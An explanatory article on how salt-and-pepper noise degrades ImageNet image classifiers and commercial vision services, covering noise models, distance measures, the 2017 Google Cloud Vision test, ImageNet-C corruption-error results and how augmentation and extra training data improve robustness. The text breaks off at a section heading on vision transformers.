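# Salt-and-pepper noise and ImageNet classifiers: why they fail, and what filtering and noise training can fix

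## Salt-and-pepper noise and how its effect on a classifier is measured

Salt-and-pepper noise, or impulse noise, changes scattered values in a digital image to the darkest or brightest level the format allows, regardless of what the picture showed there. In a grey photograph, this produces the black and white dots that give the noise its name. People can usually still recognise the subject, but image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, often fail to do so if they learned only from clean photographs. Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by filtering out the noise before classification and by adding noise to the training images. They have also tested whether remedies for random noise still work when somebody chooses the disturbance to cause an error.

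### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

Most of this research uses a version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made for a yearly competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They chose 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, so the list has 120 breeds of dog but no general category "dog". They gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each photograph showed its category. Since 2012 the set has consisted of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images, with one label per image. The team checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five labelling errors. Because the organisers keep the test labels secret, researchers commonly report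 results on the validation images. *Growing to See* (October 2026) still uses the same categories, training set and validation set.

Before a photograph is given to a classifier, it is usually shrunk until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cropped to the central 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which the file stores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing these values by 255 makes the input x a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier outputs 1,000 scores, one per category, and the predicted label f(x) is the category with the highest score.

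Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose predicted label is the true one. With N images x₁ to x_N and their true labels y₁ to y_N, the definition in *EMFormer* (2026), a paper on a network for weather forecasting that also covers ImageNet, comes to

top-1 accuracy = (number of images i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N.

The validation set has N = 50,000, so each image changes the figure by 0.002 percentage points. Blind guessing would reach about 0.1%. If a photograph shows a desk with a cup on it and the label is "desk", then "cup" counts as an error. Because the measure is this strict, many older papers report top-5 accuracy, which, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains, counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the five with the highest scores. A classifier's top-5 accuracy is never lower than its top-1 accuracy, so top-5 and top-1 figures should not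 be compared directly.

### The noise model

Salt-and-pepper noise has one parameter, the noise density p. The noise turns an original value x into a new value x′ by this rule:

- x′ = 0 with probability p/2 ("pepper"),
- x′ = 1 with probability p/2 ("salt"),
- x′ = x with probability 1 − p.

The *imnoise* function in MathWorks' MATLAB software applies this rule directly. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each value in the image. If the number is below p/2, the value becomes 0; if it is between p/2 and p, the value becomes the maximum; otherwise, the value stays the same. The density p covers salt and pepper combined. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention, so a density of 0.1 means 5% salt and 5% pepper.

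A speck carries no information about the value it replaced, but the values between the specks are exactly the original ones, so a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, is a natural countermeasure. In some pictures the damage is slightly less than p, because pepper on a black coat or salt on an overexposed sky changes nothing.

*A Review Paper* (2015), an overview of noise models in image processing, attributes such specks to defective elements in camera sensors, faulty memory, errors in converting the analogue signal to numbers, and bit errors in transmission between devices. The noise model simplifies all of these. A defective sensor element stays in the same place in every photograph, whereas the model picks new places each time. A single wrong bit in an 8-bit number shifts the value by anything from 1 to 128, and the result may not be 0 or 255.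 Accuracy under the noise model is therefore a standardised measure that only roughly predicts how a classifier would perform with a particular broken camera.

### Whole pixels and single colour values

For colour images, the rule doesn't specify whether the random draw applies to a whole pixel or separately to each of its three colour values, and software differs on this. Albumentations' *SaltAndPepper*, a function for altering training images, uses one pattern for all three colours, so an affected pixel turns entirely black or white. NVIDIA's data-loading library offers both variants and uses whole pixels by default. MathWorks counts the affected elements of the array, where each colour value is one element. JuliaHub's *Salt and Pepper* documents a separate function for each variant and notes that independent draws for each colour produce coloured specks, while a single draw per pixel produces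 black and white ones.

The same p can therefore stand for very different pictures. If the noise hits each colour value independently with probability p, a pixel escapes only if all three of its values escape, which happens with probability (1 − p)³. The share of pixels touched is

1 − (1 − p)³.

At p = 0.1, noise on single colour values touches a fraction 0.271 of the pixels, or about 13,600 in an image of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels. Noise on whole pixels touches about 5,000. Both alter about 15,053 colour values in total. To touch 10% of the pixels with independent draws for each colour value, p would have to be about 0.035. The specks also look different. On a mid-grey image, noise on single colour values turns only about a dozen pixels fully black or white, because all three values would have to jump the same way by chance. Most of the touched pixels lose just one colour value.

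Authors do not always state whether they applied the noise to whole pixels or to each colour value separately, and the word "pixel" in software documentation is not a reliable guide. scikit-image, a widely used Python library, describes its density parameter as a proportion of pixels even though the function also accepts colour arrays. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call the impulse noise in their benchmark a "color analogue" of salt-and-pepper noise, which suggests a separate draw for each colour value. Two studies that both report "10% noise" can therefore differ by a factor of almost three in the number of pixels affected.

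### Gaussian, uniform, shot and speckle noise

Experiments on salt-and-pepper noise often include other kinds of noise for comparison. Gaussian noise adds to every value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Uniform noise adds a number equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a. Shot noise simulates the random arrival of photons by drawing a random photon count for each value, with an average proportional to the value's brightness. Speckle noise adds a Gaussian random number multiplied by the value itself, so it affects bright areas more than dark ones and leaves black areas unchanged.

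The table gives each rule for a value x between 0 and 1. The formulas for Gaussian, shot and speckle noise follow the code in YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the benchmark's corruption functions. The right-hand column gives the typical size of the change (the square root of the average squared change), calculated from each rule.

| Noise | New value | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
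| Salt-and-pepper, density p | 0 or 1, each with probability p/2; otherwise x | √(p/2 · (x² + (1 − x)²)) |
| Gaussian, strength σ | x + σz, with z standard normal | σ |
| Uniform, range a | x + u, with u between −a and a | a/√3 |
| Shot, c photons at full brightness | Poisson number with mean cx, divided by c | √(x/c) |
| Speckle, strength σ | x + x·σz, with z standard normal | σx |

All of these noise types except salt-and-pepper can push a value outside the permitted range. Software then clips it, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Comparing noise strengths across papers also requires checking whether a number is a standard deviation (σ) or its square, the variance. The default variance of 0.01 in MathWorks' function corresponds to σ = 0.1.

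### The ℓ2 distance between two images

To compare kinds of noise with one another, and with changes that somebody has designed, researchers need a measure of how far an altered image lies from the original. A common one is the ℓ2 distance. It treats each image as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions and applies the theorem of Pythagoras: subtract the images value by value, square the differences, add them up and take the root,

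‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( (x′₁ − x₁)² + (x′₂ − x₂)² + … ).

Suppose salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.1 is applied separately to each colour value of a uniform grey image whose values are all 0.5. About 15,053 of the 150,528 values change, each by exactly 0.5. The squared changes add up to 15,053 × 0.25 ≈ 3,763, and the square root of this sum, about 61, is the Euclidean distance between the clean and noisy images. This distance varies little between draws, because the number of altered values has a standard deviation of only about 116. Noise on whole pixels at the same density gives the same distance on average.

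Gaussian noise of strength σ changes each of the 150,528 values by about σ, so the ℓ2 distance between the noisy image and the original is about σ × √150,528 ≈ 388σ. This equals 61 when σ ≈ 0.16, so replacing a tenth of the values with black or white changes the image about as much, in ℓ2 distance, as adding Gaussian noise of strength 0.16 to all of them.

That equivalence holds for mid-grey images before clipping. In an image made only of pure black and pure white, half of the specks change nothing and the other half change a value by a full 1, so the distance at p = 0.1 rises to about 87. Clipping reduces the distance for Gaussian noise, because it removes any change that would take a value below black or above white. Real photographs lie between these extremes, so a conversion from p to σ is always approximate. Distance also grows with the square root of the density, so four times as many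 specks only double the distance.

Two disturbances at the same ℓ2 distance can affect a classifier differently. Brightening every value of the grey image by 0.16 also produces a distance of about 61, and so does painting a black square of 71 × 71 pixels into one corner. In a photograph, the brightening would leave every outline intact, and the square would matter only if it covered the object. A classifier's scores depend on where the values change and in what pattern, but the ℓ2 distance includes only how much they change. It is therefore a fair way to compare the size of two disturbances, but their effect on accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

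### Random corruption and chosen perturbation

There are two ways to turn "how well does the classifier withstand disturbance?" into a number, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich define *corruption robustness* as average accuracy on images altered at random, without regard to the classifier. Let D be the distribution from which images x and their labels y come, and C a collection of corruptions c, each with a probability meant to approximate how often it occurs in the world. Then

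corruption robustness = E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

where P is the probability that the label is right and E the average over corruptions. For salt-and-pepper noise this means: draw a photograph, draw a noise pattern, check the predicted label and repeat. (Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, uses five fixed severities per corruption and reports a corruption error, which is a model's summed error divided by that of the early network AlexNet.) The formula keeps the original label y however heavy the noise is, so a wrong answer counts as a failing of the classifier only while people can still tell what the picture shows.

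An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change δ that somebody chooses, with a particular classifier in view, to make it err. The matching measure is worst-case accuracy within a budget b, the largest distance allowed. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

min_{‖δ‖<b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y ).

Read literally, this formula takes a single δ, adds it to every image and looks for the one that does most damage overall. The more usual version lets the attacker pick a new δ for each image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy in this way, as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error:

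P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ b ).

This number can never exceed the one for a single shared δ, because the attacker has more freedom.

A classifier's average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose that for every photograph, 1% of the possible noise patterns cause a wrong label. The classifier scores 99% under random noise, but 0% against an opponent who can choose among the same patterns, because every photograph has at least one that fools it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a standard between these extremes, *probabilistic robustness*, which requires the right answer for most perturbations instead of all. With a tolerance of 1%, this classifier would pass on every image.

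Average accuracy is also easier to measure than worst-case accuracy. It can be estimated from samples, and with 50,000 independently drawn images the standard error is at most about 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can try every δ to find the worst case, so researchers run attacks, which search for harmful perturbations, and count the images on which the search fails. A stronger attack might succeed on some of those images, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

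A good result on one measure also doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Adversarial tests often allow only tiny changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* uses the common limit for CIFAR, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images, which lets each value change by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. A speck of salt changes a mid-grey value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much. A classifier could therefore be correct everywhere within that limit and still fail on salt-and-pepper noise.

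## Google's Cloud Vision service under random noise, 2017

On 7 April 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran of the University of Washington tested noisy photographs on the demonstration website of Cloud Vision, a Google service that labels pictures, finds faces and reads printed text. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) describes the experiment. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send pictures to the service and receive its answers.) The researchers could only submit pictures and read the results. They had no access to the classifier and did not know its design, its training images or the full list of labels it could return.

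### How the test worked

For each photograph, the researchers first recorded the labels the service returned for the clean version. They then added salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 5% and submitted the picture again. If any of the original labels came back, they raised the density by 5 percentage points and tried again. They stopped and counted a success once none of the original labels came back. For photographs of faces, success meant that the service no longer detected the face, and for pictures of text, that it no longer found any text.

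They ran the label test on 100 ImageNet photographs and the face test on 40 portraits, 20 of women and 20 of men, from the Faces94 collection. Their formula applies the noise to each colour value separately, and the last column of the table gives the resulting share of pixels affected.

| Result | Images | Noise density | Pixels touched at that density |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels changed, average | 100 | 14.25% | 37% |
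| All labels changed, highest density needed | 100 | 35% | 73% |
| Face no longer detected, average | 40 | 23.8% | 56% |

At 10% noise, the service gave a photograph of a teapot the top label "Biology", and at 20% it labeled an airplane "Bird". For a clean photograph of a gazelle, it returned eight labels, including "Mammal" with 92% confidence and "Gazelle" with 91%. At 10% noise it returned only four: "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". "Ecosystem" had 84% confidence, so a program that discarded labels below 80% would have kept this wrong label.

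Hosseini and colleagues show only one picture containing text, which the service could no longer read at 35% noise. They report similar results with Gaussian noise but give no average noise strength or success rate. Their statement that enough Gaussian noise always changes the output is weak by itself, because enough noise makes any picture unrecognisable to people too.

### Reading the 14.25%

At the average noise level of 14.25%, more than a third of the pixels in a picture have at least one wrong colour value. On a mid-grey image, the ℓ2 distance from the original is the same as for Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 0.19. About 86% of the colour values are unchanged, which helps to explain why the objects remain visible. Hosseini and colleagues call the objects easily recognisable, though they describe no test with human viewers. It is much harder to call the picture only slightly damaged at 35%,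 the level at which the last of the 100 photographs lost its labels.

Raising the noise density in steps of 5 percentage points also pushes the average up, because a photograph whose labels change at 6% is recorded as 10%. If labels stay changed above a threshold density, each recorded value is up to 5 points too high, and the true average is between 9.25% and 14.25%. If the thresholds were spread evenly within the steps, it would be about 11.75%.

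Chance has the opposite effect, because the search ends at the first success and a photograph that reached 35% had gone through seven attempts. If the researchers drew a new noise pattern for each attempt, one unlucky pattern could make a photograph fail early, even though most patterns of the same density would have left some of its labels in place. Testing several patterns at each density would have separated the effect of chance from the effect of density.

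These results also don't measure how accurate the service was. Hosseini and colleagues compared the noisy labels with the service's own labels for the clean photograph, not with the true category, so replacing wrong labels with other wrong labels still counted as a success. The top label for one of their clean photographs was "Property", which is hardly a useful description.

In another respect, their criterion is stricter than top-1 accuracy, because every original label had to disappear. A photograph could lose its top label at 5% noise and stay in the test until 20% because "Wildlife" was still on the list. One therefore cannot convert the average of 14.25% into a top-1 accuracy at that density. The number of labels also matters, because a list of eight is more likely to contain an old label than a list of four.

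The paper doesn't give the size of the uploaded pictures either. If the service shrinks large uploads before classifying them, it averages neighbouring pixels and removes part of the noise, so the same noise density could do less harm to a large photograph than to a small one.

Hosseini and colleagues call their noisy images a form of adversarial example and warn that somebody could use noise to get indecent images past an automatic filter. However, the noise patterns were random and the researchers chose only the density, so their experiment tested random corruption with a stopping rule.

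### Filtering the pictures first

The researchers couldn't retrain Google's classifier, so they filtered the pictures before submitting them. For salt-and-pepper noise they used a weighted-average filter, which estimates damaged pixels from their neighbours. Hosseini had developed it with other colleagues in 2015. For Gaussian noise they used a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. They report that the service returned "mostly the same outputs" for the filtered pictures as for the clean originals, on all sample images from both collections.

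For the filtered gazelle image, the service returned the same eight labels as for the clean photograph, and no confidence value differed by more than one percentage point. After filtering, it also found the faces in the sample portraits again and read the text in the sample picture.

To measure how close a filtered picture came to the original, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For values between 0 and 1 it is

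PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared change),

in decibels, so a higher number means a smaller difference. The filtered gazelle reached 33 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6 on the scale from 0 to 255. A mid-grey image with 10% salt-and-pepper noise has a PSNR of only 16 decibels and a typical error of about 40. The filter therefore removed most of the damage, at least in this picture.

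The experiment makes a good case that filtering can help, but "mostly the same outputs" is a loose claim. The researchers give no table showing the share of photographs whose labels returned, and no rule for how many labels had to match. They wanted a filter that also preserves accuracy on clean images, but they report no results for filtered clean images. They also matched each filter to a noise type they had added themselves, whereas an operator who filters every upload doesn't know in advance which noise, if any, a picture contains.

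### Four cloud services in 2019

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tested Google's service and those of Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai. They cropped 100 cat photographs from the ImageNet validation set to 224 × 224 pixels and applied four alterations: salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian noise, rotation and removal of colour information. An attack succeeded if the service's top label was anything other than "cat". The "escape rate" is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded.

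| Service | Clean cat photographs labelled correctly | Escape rate, simple transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% |

The escape rates combine the four alterations into one figure per service. For the two kinds of noise, Goodman and Wei report success rates of about 100% on every service except Amazon's. They suspect that Amazon processed the pictures before classifying them, but they could not check. Microsoft's 100% overstates the effect of the noise, because its service had already mislabelled 42 of the cats in the unaltered pictures.

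It is unclear how much noise this took. The settings for the attack list salt-and-pepper densities from 0.01 to 0.04, while the filter experiments in the same paper use 0.1 to 0.4. By Goodman and Wei's formula, a density of 0.04 affects about 12% of the pixels and a density of 0.4 about 78%. If the lower numbers are right, Google's service failed on nearly all the cats at densities below the 5% at which Hosseini and colleagues started. That wouldn't prove that the service had become worse since 2017, because changing the top label is easier than removing every original label. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) claims that the service had instead become more robust over the previous few years, but its own experiments deal with rotation.

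Goodman and Wei tested a defence on their own network, a VGG19 classifier retrained to distinguish tench, goldfish, white sharks and cats. On pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, its accuracy rose from 50% to 95% when they combined a median filter with extra variation in the training images. Guessing among the four categories would reach 25%, and the validation set contained only 200 photographs. The result supports filtering in general but is weak evidence about a service with thousands of labels.

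### Face services after 2019

*Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) cites the 2017 result as a failure at "as little as 10% noise", which fits the teapot and the gazelle but is below the average of 14.25%. A more serious problem, which the same paper raises, is that providers change such services without adequately telling the developers who use them. A measurement from April 2017 therefore describes the version that Google was running that month.

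For face detection, the ranking of the large providers changed from one test to another. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs of people and found that Google's service handled noise better than Amazon's and Microsoft's. The paper suggests that Google may have added a step that removes noise before detection, as Hosseini and colleagues had proposed, but this is a guess made from outside the company.

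More detailed figures are available for three Chinese services. *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they could tell if two portraits showed the same person, using impulse noise at five densities between 3% and 27%. The table shows the averages over all five densities.

| Service | Accuracy, clean | Images rejected, impulse noise | Accuracy on accepted images | Overall accuracy, impulse noise |
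|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 99.7% | 84.0% | 99.4% | 15.9% |
| iFLYTEK | 98.0% | 58.4% | 93.2% | 38.8% |
| Tencent | 99.8% | 33.5% | 97.0% | 64.5% |

Most of the loss came from rejections, usually with a message that the picture contained no face. When Aliyun's service accepted noisy pictures, it was almost as accurate as on clean ones, although the accepted pictures were probably the less noisy ones. The 19 openly available recognition networks in the same study kept 73% to 95% accuracy under this noise. They had the advantage of not having to find the faces, which Kang and colleagues located and aligned before adding the noise. Face detection seems to have been the weak point of the commercial services, as it was in the portraits of 2017.

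Kang and colleagues also list a separate row for "salt-and-pepper noise". Its stated densities are 0.01% to 0.5%, and Aliyun's service rejected every image. Noise this sparse is unlikely to cause more rejections than impulse noise of 3% or more, so either the densities or the results are probably misprinted.

### Multimodal models

Many people now send photographs to multimodal models, which accept pictures and text and answer in words. A keyword search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the 2017 experiment on such a model or on a current labelling service. The closest results combine many kinds of corruption. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) gave several models the list of categories and asked them to assign each picture to one. The pictures were clean ImageNet photographs and corrupted versions from ImageNet-C. For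 comparison, the study included OpenCLIP H, a network that matches pictures with short descriptions.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy, ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy, ImageNet-C | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4% | 67.0% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 62.5% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 55.7% | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 56.1% | 17.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 40.8% | 22.1 |
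| o4-mini | 55.9% | 37.2% | 18.7 |

These losses are much smaller than the total failures of 2017 and 2019, but the tests are too different to compare directly. Impulse noise is only one of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, and an average over all of them can hide a large loss on one. The number of pictures per request also matters, since Ramachandran and colleagues sent several at a time and o4-mini did better with fewer.

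*MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for multimodal models, includes Gaussian noise but found zoom blur more harmful. Under severe distortion, GPT-4V sometimes refused to answer, much as the face services rejected pictures. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) reports that models allowed to decline were almost always right about the corrupted pictures they classified. As with Aliyun's service, this accuracy means little without knowing the share of pictures declined.

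A model may score well on noisy pictures because it handles corruption well in general, or only because it saw many similar pictures in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a large collection of web images used for training and easily found pictures with noise and blur like those in ImageNet-C. If a model scores well because it trained on such pictures, its score is little evidence of how it would handle a disturbance it has never met. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes corruption tests of multimodal models as a recent development. The salt-and-pepper figures from Hosseini and colleagues and from Goodman and Wei describe the labelling services of 2017 and 2019, and can't be used to estimate the error rate of a current one.

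## ImageNet-C: how accuracy falls with noise, from AlexNet to current models

Each team that tested commercial services chose its own pictures and noise levels, so the results cannot show whether newer classifiers withstand noise better than older ones. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, removes most of these differences. Researchers can compare old and new networks because they all test on the same altered copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

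### How the benchmark works

The benchmark contains 15 kinds of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images.

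The benchmark's code sets the strength of each severity level. In YAMLE's adapted copy, the five densities for impulse noise are 3%, 6%, 9%, 17% and 27%. The code passes the whole colour array to scikit-image's noise function, so each colour value is randomised separately. The table also gives the share of pixels affected and the typical change to a value in a uniform mid-grey image. The last column gives that typical change for shot noise, before clipping.

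| Severity | Impulse noise: colour values replaced | Impulse noise: pixels touched | Impulse noise: typical change | Shot noise: typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 8.7% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 6% | 16.9% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 9% | 24.6% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 17% | 42.8% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 27% | 61.1% | 0.26 | 0.41 |

In 2017, Google's service lost all its original labels at an average noise density of 14.25%, which lies between severities 3 and 4. The table also shows that different noise types at the same severity can alter an image by different amounts. At severity 5, shot noise alters a mid-grey image considerably more than impulse noise does, although the reverse can be true for dark images.

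Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, and the compression itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Researchers could instead generate the noise in memory, but the stored files are strongly preferred in the benchmark's instructions, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, so that everyone tests on identical noise patterns.

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not been trained on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. Training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed. For tuning a method before the final test, they supply four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

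### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain error rate says little about whether a network did well on a particular one. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare every network with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. (A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and combines their responses over many layers.) Let E₁ to E₅ be a network's top-1 error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ those of AlexNet. The corruption error is

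CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

in percent. AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition, and lower is better. The average of a network's 15 corruption errors is its mean corruption error, or mCE.

A second measure leaves out the errors that a network already makes on clean images. With E₀ and A₀ as the clean error rates of the network and of AlexNet,

relative CE = (E₁ + … + E₅ − 5E₀) / (A₁ + … + A₅ − 5A₀).

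The numerator is five times the average number of percentage points the network loses to the corruption. A relative CE of 100 means the network loses as many points as AlexNet.

Impulse noise was the hardest of the 15 corruptions for AlexNet, with an average error of 92.3%, compared with 89.4% for shot noise and 88.6% for Gaussian noise. AlexNet's high error limits how high a network's impulse-noise CE can go. A network that guessed blindly would be wrong 99.9% of the time but would score only about 108, so a score in the nineties is close to total failure. For brightness changes, where AlexNet's average error was 56.5%, blind guessing would score 177.

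Papers do not all calculate "mCE" the same way. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, use the term for the plain average error, without dividing by AlexNet's. By that definition, AlexNet would score about 79 on ImageNet-C instead of 100, and the later network ResNet-50 would score about 61 instead of 76.7. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of corrupted Tamil handwriting, divides by the errors of a different network, VGG16-BN. A reader who compares mCE figures without checking the definitions could mistake a change of formula for progress.

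### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network from 2015, has an error rate of 23.9% on clean photographs, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. But under impulse noise its CE is 83, meaning it makes 83% as many errors as AlexNet. AlexNet's average error under this noise is 92.3%, so ResNet-50's is about 76.6%.

The table shows how this compares with other networks of the period. The average errors are calculated in the same way, from rounded CEs.

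| Network | Clean error | Impulse-noise CE | Average error, impulse noise | Relative CE, impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 92.3% | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 100 | 92% | 125 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 95 | 88% | 122 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 91 | 84% | 111 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 83 | 77% | 107 |

VGG-11 is 12.5 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet on clean images but no more accurate under impulse noise, which makes it the clearest case of an accuracy gain that disappears under noise.

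ResNet-50's relative CE of 107 means that it lost slightly more points to impulse noise than AlexNet did, about 53 compared with 49. Its relative CE over all 15 corruptions was 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that ResNet-50 classified more corrupted images correctly mainly because it was more accurate on clean images.

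This conclusion depends on counting lost percentage points, which favours weak networks. AlexNet labelled only 56.5% of the clean images correctly, so it could not lose more than 56.5 points. Under impulse noise, it lost 86% of its correct answers, while ResNet-50, which started at 76.1%, lost 69%. By this measure, ResNet-50 was clearly more robust, although its average accuracy under noise was still poor, at 23%.

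The pattern did not hold for all networks of the time. DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-101, two convolutional designs that combine more features than ResNet-50, had relative scores of 92.8 and 80.1 over all corruptions. DenseNet-121's clean error was 25.6%, slightly worse than ResNet-50's. Multigrid networks, which process the picture at several scales at once, also handled noise noticeably better than ResNet-50 at a similar clean error. So even in 2019, a network's design affected its performance under noise separately from its clean accuracy.

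### How often slight noise flips a prediction

ImageNet-C includes severe damage, but a classifier can also be unstable under noise that people hardly notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure this. For the noise tests, it contains a sequence of more than 30 frames for each photograph. The first frame is the clean picture and each of the others is the same picture with a little fresh noise. The flip probability is the share of noisy frames whose predicted label differs from the label for the clean frame:

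FP = P( f(noisy frame) ≠ f(clean frame) ).

This formula doesn't use the true label. A classifier that gives a teapot the same wrong label in every frame has a perfect flip probability of zero, while a change from a wrong label to the right one counts against the classifier as a flip. Flip probability therefore measures how consistent a classifier is, and accuracy has to be measured separately.

On ImageNet-P, AlexNet changed its prediction in 23.65% of the frames with slight Gaussian noise and 30.06% of those with slight shot noise. ResNet-50's rates were 59% and 58% of AlexNet's, or about 14% and 17%. ImageNet-P's ten perturbations don't include impulse noise, so these figures cannot be extended to a few specks of salt and pepper.

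Under slight noise, ResNet-50 kept most of its advantage over AlexNet. Its flip rate was 59% of AlexNet's, close to the 55% ratio of their clean error rates. But more accurate networks were not always more stable. SqueezeNet, a very small network, had a clean error rate of 41.8%, slightly lower than AlexNet's, but changed its prediction about one and a half times as often under Gaussian noise.

### Size, training data and augmentation

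Changing one thing about a network and keeping the rest the same would show what improves the scores. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) comes close to doing this with ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101. It compares larger networks, networks trained on more photographs, and networks trained on altered versions of the photographs (data augmentation). The accuracy column is again calculated from the CE.

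| Network and training | Clean error | Impulse-noise CE | Average accuracy, impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 83 | 23% |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 21.7% | 76 | 30% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 22.4% | 63 | 42% |
| ResNet-50 with squeeze-and-excitation | 22.4% | 66 | 39% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.5% | 68 | 37% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 23.3% | 47 | 57% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 44 | 59% |
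| ResNeXt-101 | 20.7% | 71 | 34% |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram photographs | 17.8% | 51 | 53% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1% | 34 | 69% |

ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many images as the usual training set, and the Instagram collection has about a thousand times as many. Squeeze-and-excitation is an added component that strengthens some of the network's internal signals and weakens others, depending on the picture. AugMix blends several altered versions of a photograph into one. DeepAugment sends each photograph through a randomly damaged network that was built to compress or enlarge images, and trains the classifier on the distorted results.

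Increasing network size alone improved accuracy under noise the least. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50 (60 million vs. 25.5 million) but gained only about 6 points of accuracy under impulse noise. Pretraining on ten times the data gained about 18 points and DeepAugment about 33, while neither changed the clean error by more than 1.5 points. When training methods differ, a network's error on clean photographs is therefore a poor guide to its error under noise. The older networks in the 2019 comparison were all trained on clean photographs, which may be why their scores followed clean accuracy more closely.

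More data did not fully replace augmentation. The ResNeXt-101 trained on a thousand times as many photographs made about 50% more errors under impulse noise than the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, although it did better on clean images. The comparison is imperfect because the training images differed in content as well as number.

When a new method improves on a published mCE by two or three points, the gain may come from details of the training rather than the method. Hendrycks and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with different software and got an mCE of 80.6 instead of 76.7.

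The same study checked whether performance on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs predicts performance on photographs with real blur, and found that the networks ranked similarly on both. It did not check this for noise.

Augmentation can also help without pictures that look noisy. Raj and Gandhi started training networks on blurred photographs and gradually made the photographs sharper, using mostly sharp ones for the final 80% of training. On ImageNet-100-C, a version with 100 of the 1,000 categories, this lowered the average error over all corruptions by up to 4.43%. The gain is much smaller than DeepAugment's, but the two can't be compared directly because the categories and scoring rules differ.

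### Vision transformers

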